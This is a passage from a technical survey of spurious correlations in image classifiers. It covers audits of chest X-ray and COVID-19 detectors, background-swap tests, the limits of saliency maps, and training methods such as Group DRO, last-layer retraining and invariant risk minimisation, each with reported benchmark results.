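Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. This result shows that the images contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. A classifier can rely on something else even when a feature separates the groups perfectly.

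To test whether the network used a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia, researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each of two hospitals and a pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They then trained a network on each set and tested it on patients from the training hospitals and from Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, training hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
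|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
| 9% | 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

The internal score rose as the hospital became more informative, which is good evidence that the networks used it. The evidence that they performed worse in Indiana is weaker, because the confidence intervals overlap. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, found a similar pattern with colour. When they raised the share of white trucks in the training data from 75% to 90%, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2% on test images with the same bias, while average precision on the original test images fell by 21%.

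Even this kind of experiment doesn't show which pixels the classifier uses. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals, so a classifier could use them to identify the hospital. But when Zech and colleagues divided NIH chest X-rays into 49 regions, their classifier could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions, on average. Covering the token would not have stopped it from identifying the hospital.

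The problem also existed inside a single hospital, where a breakdown by hospital would not have revealed it. A network made no errors in 6,254 test images when distinguishing portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed only when they looked through the images that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours.

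*When More is Less* (2023) tested combinations of four public chest X-ray datasets and nine diagnostic labels. In 43% of these settings, a model trained on data from two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy across both than a model trained on data from only one. Balancing the data only sometimes removed the spurious correlation.

### Keeping the object and changing the background

A contrastive test is more direct, because it changes only the suspected feature. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. They grouped some of its categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images in each. They then used an algorithm to cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds.

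Two of the resulting test sets matter most. In Mixed-Same, each object has a background from another image of its own class, such as an insect on the leaf where a different insect had been. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class and carries no information about the label. The background gap is

accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

The gap was between 6 and 14 percentage points for networks trained on the whole of ImageNet, and between 13 and 22 points for networks trained only on images of the nine classes. These figures slightly understate the effect of a wrong background, because about one in nine random backgrounds comes from the right class by chance. A gap of 14 points therefore corresponds to a drop of almost 16 points when the background always comes from the wrong class.

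Mixed-Same serves as a control because cutting and pasting can itself damage an image, leaving rough edges and traces of the old background. One of the ImageNet networks scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Accuracy fell by about 14 points even when the new background suited the object, so only the further 6-point drop on Mixed-Rand reflects a change in the class of background. An auditor who compared only the originals with Mixed-Rand would wrongly attribute the full 20-point loss to that change.

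The same caution applies to their finding that an ordinarily trained network needed the background for about 35% of images. They counted an image if the network classified the original correctly and the Mixed-Rand version incorrectly, which includes images that failed because of the editing. They also report that for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made a network predict the background's class. They searched for these worst-case backgrounds, so the figure shows that such errors can happen but not how often they will.

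Removing the object has problems too. If a black rectangle covers it, the rectangle's size is a clue to the class, since fish and vehicles tend to fill different amounts of a picture. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects alone, against black, and then tested it on backgrounds alone. It scored about 23%, compared with 11% for guessing. An auditor can use several artificial backgrounds to reduce the risk that the result depends on one of them. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), for example, places the same cut-out objects on black, on white and on random noise.

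Generative models make smoother edits, but they can add unrequested content. Xiao and colleagues decided against using one to fill the hole left by a removed object, because a model trained on photographs might learn to repair a damaged flower by adding an insect. The same problem could affect edited medical images. *RoentMod* describes a model that adds a chosen disease to a chest X-ray. When its developers added one disease to X-rays with no findings, existing diagnostic models also raised their predictions for other diseases. The diagnostic models may well be using a shortcut, since some diseases often occur together in training data. But the editing model could have learned the same association and drawn signs of a second disease as well, in which case the diagnostic models would be partly right. Radiologists could tell the two explanations apart by labelling the edited images without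 knowing what was added.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure a classifier's reliance on features that an auditor can add to an input, such as a hospital's name in the corner of an X-ray. The auditor adds the feature to inputs that lack it and that the classifier does not assign to a given class, then calculates the share that move into that class. Adebayo and colleagues treat a share above 85% as proof of reliance and shares below 10% for every class as absence of reliance. Most real classifiers probably fall between these thresholds.

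Tests of this kind also work on text. Suppose a classifier separates complaints from other customer messages, and complaints in the training data were longer. The auditor could add a neutral sentence about opening hours to each message and count how many predictions change to "complaint". But the new sentence changes the words as well as the length. A control like Mixed-Same would replace a neutral sentence of equal length with the new one, so that only the words change.

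### Searching the errors for groups nobody suspected

The tests described so far only work if the auditor already suspects a particular feature. To search without a suspected feature, an auditor can collect the images of a class that the classifier got wrong, describe each by its activations in one of the network's last layers, and cluster the images by similarity. A person then tries to identify what the images in each cluster have in common. ExMap instead clusters saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced the classifier's answer.

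The method works because a spurious feature concentrates errors in a small group. Suppose a class of birds has 1,000 test images, 50 of them with an unusual background such as bamboo, and the classifier gets 40% of those 50 wrong and 3% of the rest. It makes 20 errors on the bamboo images and about 28 on the others. Bamboo appears in 5% of the images but in about 41% of the errors, so a cluster of birds in bamboo should be easy to notice.

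Such a cluster suggests a spurious feature but does not confirm one. A property may be common among the errors because it is common among all images, so the auditor has to measure the error rate on every image that has it. A cluster can also show a high error rate by chance. If each of 20 clusters independently has a 5% chance of doing so, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, so the check needs fresh images. Even then, the person may have named the wrong property. A bamboo forest is dark as well as green, for example, and either could cause the errors. Swapping the background while keeping the lighting on the bird constant could help to show which one does.

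Clustering cannot find a feature that causes no errors in the available data. If every waterbird in the test set is on water, a classifier that uses only the background will get them all right.

### What saliency maps miss

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a score for its influence on the classifier's output. Many methods calculate the score from how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. Saliency maps are attractive for an audit because they seem to require neither a suspected spurious feature nor a known misclassification. In a well-known example from 2016, this kind of explanation showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

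Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such methods work when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They planted spurious features in training data so that they knew what each network relied on. One task was to estimate the age of children's bones from X-rays of the hand. For this task, they pasted a hospital tag onto the images of every child below puberty. In other versions, the planted feature was a striped pattern or a blurred background. They compared networks that relied on these features with networks that did not.

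When the tag was in the image, four saliency methods highlighted it. Their maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from networks that did not rely on the tag also resembled the ideal map, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it. Guided Backprop was the best method at finding the tag, but it also gave the most false alarms.

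The saliency maps had nothing to highlight on images without the tag and gave no reliable warning. This is a serious limitation if the tag is rare, since an auditor who inspects a few images will probably not see a tagged one. Every saliency method had difficulty with the blurred background even when it was present, perhaps because blur has no distinct shape for a person to recognise in a map.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The medians for classifiers that relied on a spurious feature were:

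| Explanation shown | Not told about possible spurious features | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. The explanations seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful, but only the people who saw TCAV scores and knew what to suspect rejected the faulty classifiers. TCAV cannot help with an unknown feature because the concept must be defined first.

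Whether explanation methods can detect unknown spurious correlations is still partly open. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some may be able to. Adebayo and colleagues cite 2021 experiments on text in which the value of saliency methods depended on the task, the dataset and the spurious feature. It is reasonable to use saliency maps to suggest features the classifier might be using, then check each one by editing the input. When a map is used to check a suspected feature, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the feature and computing the map for the class it favours.

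### COVID-19 detectors and the edges of the X-ray

Audits of COVID-19 detectors combined several of these methods. In 2020, many research groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The groups often took all their positive training images from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. Such datasets did not allow a breakdown by source, because no source contained both classes.

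DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took positive images from a public collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and negative images from 112,120 NIH X-rays. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they audited hundreds of models to allow for random variation in training. The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region.

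They considered other explanations for the loss. Simpler networks had the same problem. The problem also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a difference in labelling was not the main cause. More surprisingly, networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also performed poorly on the combined set of NIH and publicly collected images, even though both classes in the Spanish set came from one region.

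Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the left–right markers, the edges of the image, and arrows drawn on the published figures. DeGrave and colleagues then tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. In the negative image, the swap raised the log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. In the positive image, it lowered the log-odds by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect on the positive image, and about four did on the negative one. A marker can therefore determine the prediction, but a single pair of images is not enough to tell how often this happens. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of an image also raised the prediction.

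DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should be required to apply explanation methods before clinical use. That seems too optimistic given Adebayo and colleagues' findings. The maps helped here because the markers were visible and present in the images inspected, but the swaps gave stronger evidence.

The second conclusion, that a test at a new hospital can also miss a spurious feature, is better supported. The study's networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, and they could still recognise both at other hospitals. If more men than women have the disease at both the old and new hospitals, a classifier that relies on sex will pass the test at both.

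Later studies suggest that the fault depends heavily on how people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one kind of clue, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that clue. The study found sharpness and contrast clues in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain clues that the study did not test for.

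Performance can also vary within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from the same institution, collected over overlapping periods, and obtained an AUROC of 76% on one and 67% on the other. A similar drop between hospitals therefore does not by itself show that a classifier relies on hospital-specific features.

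### Large pretrained models

Networks trained on large, varied datasets seem to rely on backgrounds less, but they still use them. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, more accurate ImageNet networks tended to have smaller background gaps, although they were also better at guessing the class from the background alone. More data does not seem to fully explain the smaller gaps. When Xiao and colleagues varied the amount of training data from a quarter of their nine-class dataset to four times its size, accuracy rose with more data but the gap hardly changed. Training with finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points.

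Vision-language models learn from pictures and their captions, and can classify an image by choosing the phrase that fits it best. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) reports that these models also rely too much on backgrounds, though less than ordinary classifiers do. In the paper's example, OpenAI's CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, chose "apple" with 99% confidence when shown a tight crop of an apple, but "tennis ball" with 89% confidence when shown the whole photograph.

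The dataset CounterAnimal (2024) provides a broader test. According to Janouskova and colleagues, it shows each animal against a common background and a rare one, and CLIP does well on the first but significantly worse on the second. The backgrounds are sorted partly by CLIP's performance, so the dataset shows that CLIP's accuracy can depend on the background but probably exaggerates how often this would matter in an ordinary collection. Other models may fail on different backgrounds, so a developer who builds on a pretrained model should repeat the test on that model, with backgrounds from the intended setting.

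Comparing a classifier's output on the whole picture with its output on a crop of the object is a quick way to measure how much it relies on the background, now that general-purpose detectors can find objects without training on the classes in question. In another of Janouskova and colleagues' examples, CLIP labelled the crop "plug" but correctly labelled the whole picture "car". In their experiments, using only the crop improved accuracy on unusual backgrounds and reduced it on ordinary ones. If the comparison shows that a model relies on the background, the developer has to consult the requirement to decide whether that reliance is a fault.

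## Training a classifier to withstand changed correlations

If an audit shows that a classifier relies on a feature the requirement forbids, the developer has to train it differently. The choice of method depends mainly on what the developer knows. The most direct methods use group labels, which record each image's class and spurious feature. A developer without these labels may still know which hospital or camera supplied each image, or may be able to edit the images.

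Most of the standard methods date from 2019 to 2022, and researchers usually report their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The score of ordinary training (ERM) varies a lot between studies. It was 60.0% when Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to convergence and 74.9% in a later comparison. A method's score is therefore hard to interpret without the ERM score from the same study.

### Balancing the groups

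Under ERM, the 56 waterbirds on land have little influence beside the 3,498 landbirds on land. The simplest remedy is to give every group the same influence. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, define three ways to balance classes, which work for groups too:

- Subsetting keeps equally many images from each group. On Waterbirds this means 56 from each, or 224 in total, and the developer discards 95% of the data.
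- Upsampling keeps everything but first picks a group at random and then an image from that group. Each waterbird on land then appears about 62 times as often as each landbird on land.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on images from small groups by the same ratio. On average it is equivalent to upsampling.

In balanced data, the background no longer predicts the class. In the two-clue example, its contribution to the log-odds falls from 2.94 to zero, leaving the shape as the only predictive clue.

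Both approaches worked well in early experiments on Waterbirds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for subsetting and 74.9% for ERM. Subsetting left only 224 images, which were enough for a network that had already learned from ImageNet. Sagawa and colleagues found that upsampling raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% when they tuned both methods carefully.

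Balancing uses fixed weights, although some groups are harder to fit than others, so it can fail to help the worst group. On MultiNLI, a dataset in which the classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, upsampling scored 64.8% on the worst group, compared with 66.4% for ERM.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the classifier f with the smallest value of

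max over groups g of R_g(f),

where R_g(f) is the average training loss on group g. This is the worst-case goal from the first section, with groups in place of domains. Optimising the maximum directly is unstable, because the worst group can change from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and alternate between two steps. One step adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss. The other raises the weights of groups with high loss:

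new q_g = q_g × exp(η × R_g) / (sum of q_h × exp(η × R_h) over all groups h).

The step size η controls how quickly the weights change. Suppose four groups start with weights of 25% each and have losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, and η = 0.01. If the losses stayed the same for 100 updates, the weights would become 60%, 22%, 9% and 9%. In practice, the first group's loss falls as its weight rises, and the weights stop changing once the worst groups have similar losses.

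This procedure has little effect on a network that can memorise its training data. When every training image has a loss near zero, the worst group's loss is near zero too, and there is nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO needs strong regularisation, meaning restrictions that stop the network from fitting every training image. They tried a penalty on large parameters 10,000 times the usual size, and separately tried stopping early. The worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were:

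| Regularisation | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Large penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation alone made ERM worse. A regularised network cannot fit every training example, and because ERM minimises average loss, the errors fall mostly on the smallest group, where they raise the average least. Group DRO instead minimises the loss on the worst-performing group, even if the average loss rises.

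Even with the large penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. This term is about eight times larger for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land, so training concentrates on the smaller group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With full tuning, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%.

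Recent experiments give similar scores. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) report 91.6% for Group DRO and 70.8% for ERM in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) report 86.0% for Group DRO in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*. Their ERM score was only 23.7%, with a standard deviation of 21 points between runs, so the size of their gain is not informative.

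Group DRO protects only the groups that the developer has defined, and every training image needs a group label. Under the X-ray specification, five hospitals and two types of machine would already give 40 groups, some with very few patients. Sagawa and colleagues used up to 64 groups in supplementary experiments, and their results suggest the method tolerates imperfect group definitions.

A small group may also be a poor sample of the inputs it represents. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports that existing robust methods fail when the minority group's images differ between training and test, even if the only change is how the developer splits the data. It extends Group DRO to guard against changes within each group as well, assuming that smaller groups may change more.

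### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a typical image network multiplies each of the features computed by the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues showed in 2022 that changing these weights is often enough. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), has four steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
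3. Assemble a small set of images with equally many from each group, normally from data held out of training.
4. Train a new last layer on this set by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the last step with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% they list for Group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The comparison slightly favours DFR because it trains on validation images that Group DRO uses only for tuning. But DFR needs far fewer group labels, and the last step takes minutes.

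The method works because the network has already learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks by ERM on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on ordinary composite images and on birds against plain grey. They obtained these worst-group accuracies:

| Training images | Test on landscapes | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the class in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
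| Background matches the class in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the class in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network's training data contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. The network did badly on such images but recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class scores for an image are close to the sum of the scores for its background and its bird taken separately. This resembles the two-clue example, in which the log-odds add. The new last layer can reduce the background's share of the sum without learning what a bird looks like.

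ImageNet pretraining may explain part of this result, since it gives the network features for animals before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar test without pretraining. They placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture that was harder to recognise, such as a car or a truck, and made the digit spuriously correlated with the picture's class. When the digit matched the class in 99% of training images, a new last layer could recover the class nearly as well as a network trained without the digit. Recovery was poor only when the digit always matched the class and the picture was much harder to recognise than the digit.

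LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out data have the same imbalance as the training data. In 2025, Hill and colleagues (a group that includes LaBonte) tested whether this was due to how features of training images cluster around their class averages, but their experiments did not support that explanation. They found that retraining gave no improvement over ERM when the held-out set really had the same group balance as the training set, and large improvements when its balance was better. A developer who retrains the last layer on a random sample of the original data should therefore expect little benefit.

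DFR still performs well in recent comparisons. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls last-layer retraining the state-of-the-art approach to group robustness, and Yadav and colleagues list 92.3% for DFR on Waterbirds.

### What last-layer retraining leaves in place

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, so the network's features still describe the background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that DFR gave zero weight to 65% of the features on Waterbirds and 96% on a set of skin images in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. Some of the discarded features responded mainly to the patches. Some of the features with large weights responded only to the lesion, but others responded to the lesion when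 there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Retraining the last layer cannot separate these two responses because they belong to the same feature.

The skin results also show the cost to other groups:

| Skin images | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

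Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one on which ERM did worst. After retraining, accuracy is lowest on benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rises only to 77.7%. The high accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch may also overstate the classifier's reliability. No such images existed, so they pasted patches onto malignant lesions in the validation and test sets, and the new last layer may have learned to recognise pasted patches.

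Retraining the last layer also has less effect than training the whole network on the same data. An ImageNet network classifies by shape rather than texture in 21.4% of images where the two conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures. Training the entire network on those images raises it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with last-layer retraining and to 60.3% with full training.

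Sometimes the core feature does not reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks can discard important attributes in earlier layers, so they train the new classifier on selected features from every layer. They report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### When the training images have no group labels

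Labelling the background of every training image can be expensive. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a network's errors in place of these labels. They first train a network by ERM for a limited number of steps and list the training images it misclassifies. A network tends to learn the easy spurious rule first, so most of these errors should come from groups where the rule fails, such as waterbirds on land. They then train a second network from scratch, with each listed image repeated λ times.

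Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, compared with 74.9% for ERM. Liu and colleagues report that the method closed 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO across four image and text datasets.

The method depends heavily on when the first network stops training. After a single pass through the data, an ERM network trained by Sagawa and colleagues classified only 7.1% of the worst group's training images correctly, so nearly all of that group would be on the list of errors. After training to convergence, it classified every training image correctly, and the list would be empty. Liu and colleagues choose the number of steps and the value of λ by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, and they found these labels essential. The method therefore does without group labels only on the training images. On Waterbirds,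 the validation set is a quarter the size of the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a developer who has a group-labelled validation set should train on it, as DFR does, rather than use it only for tuning.

Automatic Feature Reweighting, a 2023 method that Hill and colleagues analyse, applies the same idea to the last layer. It weights each held-out image by exp(−γp), where p is the probability the ERM network gives to the correct class and γ is a constant, and it also corrects for class size. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Hill and colleagues conclude that the method works by implicitly balancing the groups. It can therefore go wrong when images are hard for other reasons. For example, a mislabelled bird image also has a low p, so it gets a large weight.

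A newer option is to have a vision-language model label the backgrounds. Feng, Liao and Lin (2026), in *Rank2Replace*, tested several methods with such labels on four image datasets, giving every method the same features from a frozen pretrained network. Among the methods that use labels, DFR had the best average worst-group accuracy, at 62.5% with correct labels and 61.3% with the best set of model-generated ones. Random errors did more damage, lowering worst-group accuracy by 3.6 to 18.6 percentage points, depending on the method, when half the labels were wrong. Automatic labelling could remove much of the cost of group labels if the developer already knows which feature to ask about.

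### When the developer knows the domains but not the feature

A developer who knows which source each image came from, but not which feature is spurious, can use invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. IRM assumes that a spurious feature predicts the label more reliably in some sources than in others. It searches for a representation of the input on which the same final classifier is the best possible for every training source.

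Checking this directly would mean finding the best classifier for each domain at every step of training. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the check with a derivative. Let φ(x) be the network's output for input x, expressed as log-odds, and multiply it by a number w. If the output is already the best possible in domain e, making every answer slightly more or less confident cannot reduce the risk there. The derivative of the risk with respect to w is then zero at w = 1. Training minimises the sum over domains of

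Rᵉ(φ) + λ × [dRᵉ(wφ)/dw at w = 1]²,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Colored MNIST, the digit task from the first section, shows what the penalty measures. Take a rule that uses only the colour and always gives log-odds a to the class the colour indicates, which corresponds to a probability of s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). With the usual logistic loss, the derivative is −a(1 − s) when the colour is right and as when it is wrong. If the colour is right in a share p of the domain, the average is

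−p × a(1 − s) + (1 − p) × as = a(s − p).

The penalty is therefore zero when the rule's confidence s equals its actual accuracy p in that domain. Colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, so no single confidence gives a colour rule zero penalty in both. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in each domain, so a shape rule with a confidence of 75% has no penalty in either.

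The penalty matters only when its weight λ is large. A colour rule with 85% confidence has an average risk of 0.42, against 0.56 for the shape rule, and its penalty is only 0.0075 in each domain. λ must reach about 20 before the shape rule beats every rule based on colour alone.

In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) reached 66.9% accuracy in the test domain, compared with 17.1% for empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A classifier using shape alone could reach at most 75%. IRM also did better in a more recent test on Colored MNIST, where Medina and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 64.6% for IRM and 25.1% for ERM.

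### How invariant risk minimisation fails

The penalty depends on one number per domain, so a classifier can satisfy it while still using the spurious feature. Suppose the shape indicates the correct label 95% of the time instead of 75%, and the colours behave as before. One classifier assigns a probability of 99.3% to the label indicated by both shape and colour when they agree, and 71% to the label indicated by shape when they conflict. The derivative in its penalty is zero in both training domains, because overconfidence on some images exactly cancels underconfidence on others. Its average risk is 0.144, compared with 0.199 for the best classifier that uses only shape. The IRM objective is therefore lower for the classifier that uses colour, however large λ is.

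This classifier relies on colour slightly more than an ERM classifier would, since ERM gives the label indicated by the shape a probability of 77% when the clues conflict. It always follows the shape, so its accuracy does not suffer, but its confidence is too low when the clues conflict. In a domain where the colour is right only 10% of the time, the clues conflict in 86% of images, and the classifier is right on 99.4% of those. Under the earlier rule of refusing whenever the estimated probability of error exceeds 20%, the system would still refuse all of them.

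Kamath and colleagues gave such examples in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), showing that the practical form of IRM can fail on problems very similar to Colored MNIST. In the original Colored MNIST, where shape predicts the label 75% of the time, no second solution like the one above exists among classifiers that treat the two classes alike. This may help to explain why the method succeeds there.

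Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski identified a different problem in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). In their linear model, a classifier can use spurious features and still fully satisfy the invariance condition if those features vary in at least as many dimensions as there are training domains. Colored MNIST has one spurious dimension and two domains, but photographs from two hospitals or ten cameras can differ in many more ways than there are domains. Rosenfeld et al. also showed that a non-linear classifier can come very close to satisfying the condition on the training domains and still behave like one trained with ERM in a sufficiently different test domain.

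Recent experiments with IRM have had mixed results. On Waterbirds, Medina and colleagues measured 84.4% for IRM, close to their score for Group DRO. But they drew equal numbers of images from each domain for IRM and not for ERM, so the sampling may explain some of the difference between those two. They also tested the hardest version of Spawrious, a synthetic dataset in which dog breeds appear against different backgrounds in training and testing, and worst-group accuracy was 35.2% for IRM and 54.9% for ERM. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, when the domain or group labels were correct, IRM had the highest average accuracy of the methods that use them. IRM is worth trying for a developer with only a few domains, but a low penalty doesn't guarantee that the classifier has stopped using the spurious feature.

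### Aligning features across domains

Other methods try to give the features the same distribution in every domain. CORAL matches the features' averages and correlations, while MMD compares their whole distributions. DANN trains a second network to identify the domain from the features, and adjusts the network that produces the features until the second one fails.

Alignment can remove too much when class frequencies differ between domains. In Zech and colleagues' data, the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH differed by 33 percentage points. If the features had the same distribution at both hospitals, a classifier would predict pneumonia equally often at each, so its two error rates would add up to at least 33 percentage points. Aligning the features separately within each class avoids this problem in principle, but it can be unstable. CDANN, which uses this approach, scored 21.0%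 on the worst group of Colored MNIST in Medina and colleagues' experiments, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

On the hard version of Spawrious, MMD, CORAL and DANN all scored within about a point of ERM. This is consistent with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's broader comparison with ERM, which the next section describes.

Medina and colleagues' method, eX2L, needs labels for the spurious feature. It trains one network to predict the class and another to predict the background, computes a saliency map for each, and penalises overlap between the maps. It scored 66.3% on the hard version of Spawrious, 11 points better than ERM, and 87.5% on Waterbirds. The method may be less useful for features with no clear location, such as blur, because saliency maps often miss them.

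### Changing the background

A developer who can separate objects from their backgrounds can break the correlation between them in the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with Xiao and colleagues' composite images, retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network. With a last layer trained on ordinary photographs, the network scored 92% on objects against black backgrounds and 86% on objects against random backgrounds. Retraining on images with random backgrounds significantly improved both scores. When the retraining data also included ordinary photographs, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only slightly.

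Generative models can supply the new backgrounds. For each Waterbirds training image, Yadav and colleagues used one model to find the bird, a second to trace its outline, and a third to paint four new scenes around it, such as a lake, a mountain or a forest. They first trained the network to produce similar features for pictures of the same bird in different scenes, and then trained it as a classifier, with two rounds of balanced ERM followed by Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary ERM. When they skipped the first stage and used the new images only as extra training data, it was 89.6%. Starting Group DRO without the ERM rounds also lowered worst-group accuracy by about 4.8 points.

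The gain from all this work depends on the dataset:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| DFR | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Generated backgrounds | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

MetaShift and NICO++ contain real photographs of objects in different settings. Generated backgrounds outperformed DFR by about nine points on MetaShift, but any gain on Waterbirds and NICO++ was within the variation between runs. The best methods now perform too similarly on Waterbirds for its scores to help a developer choose between them.

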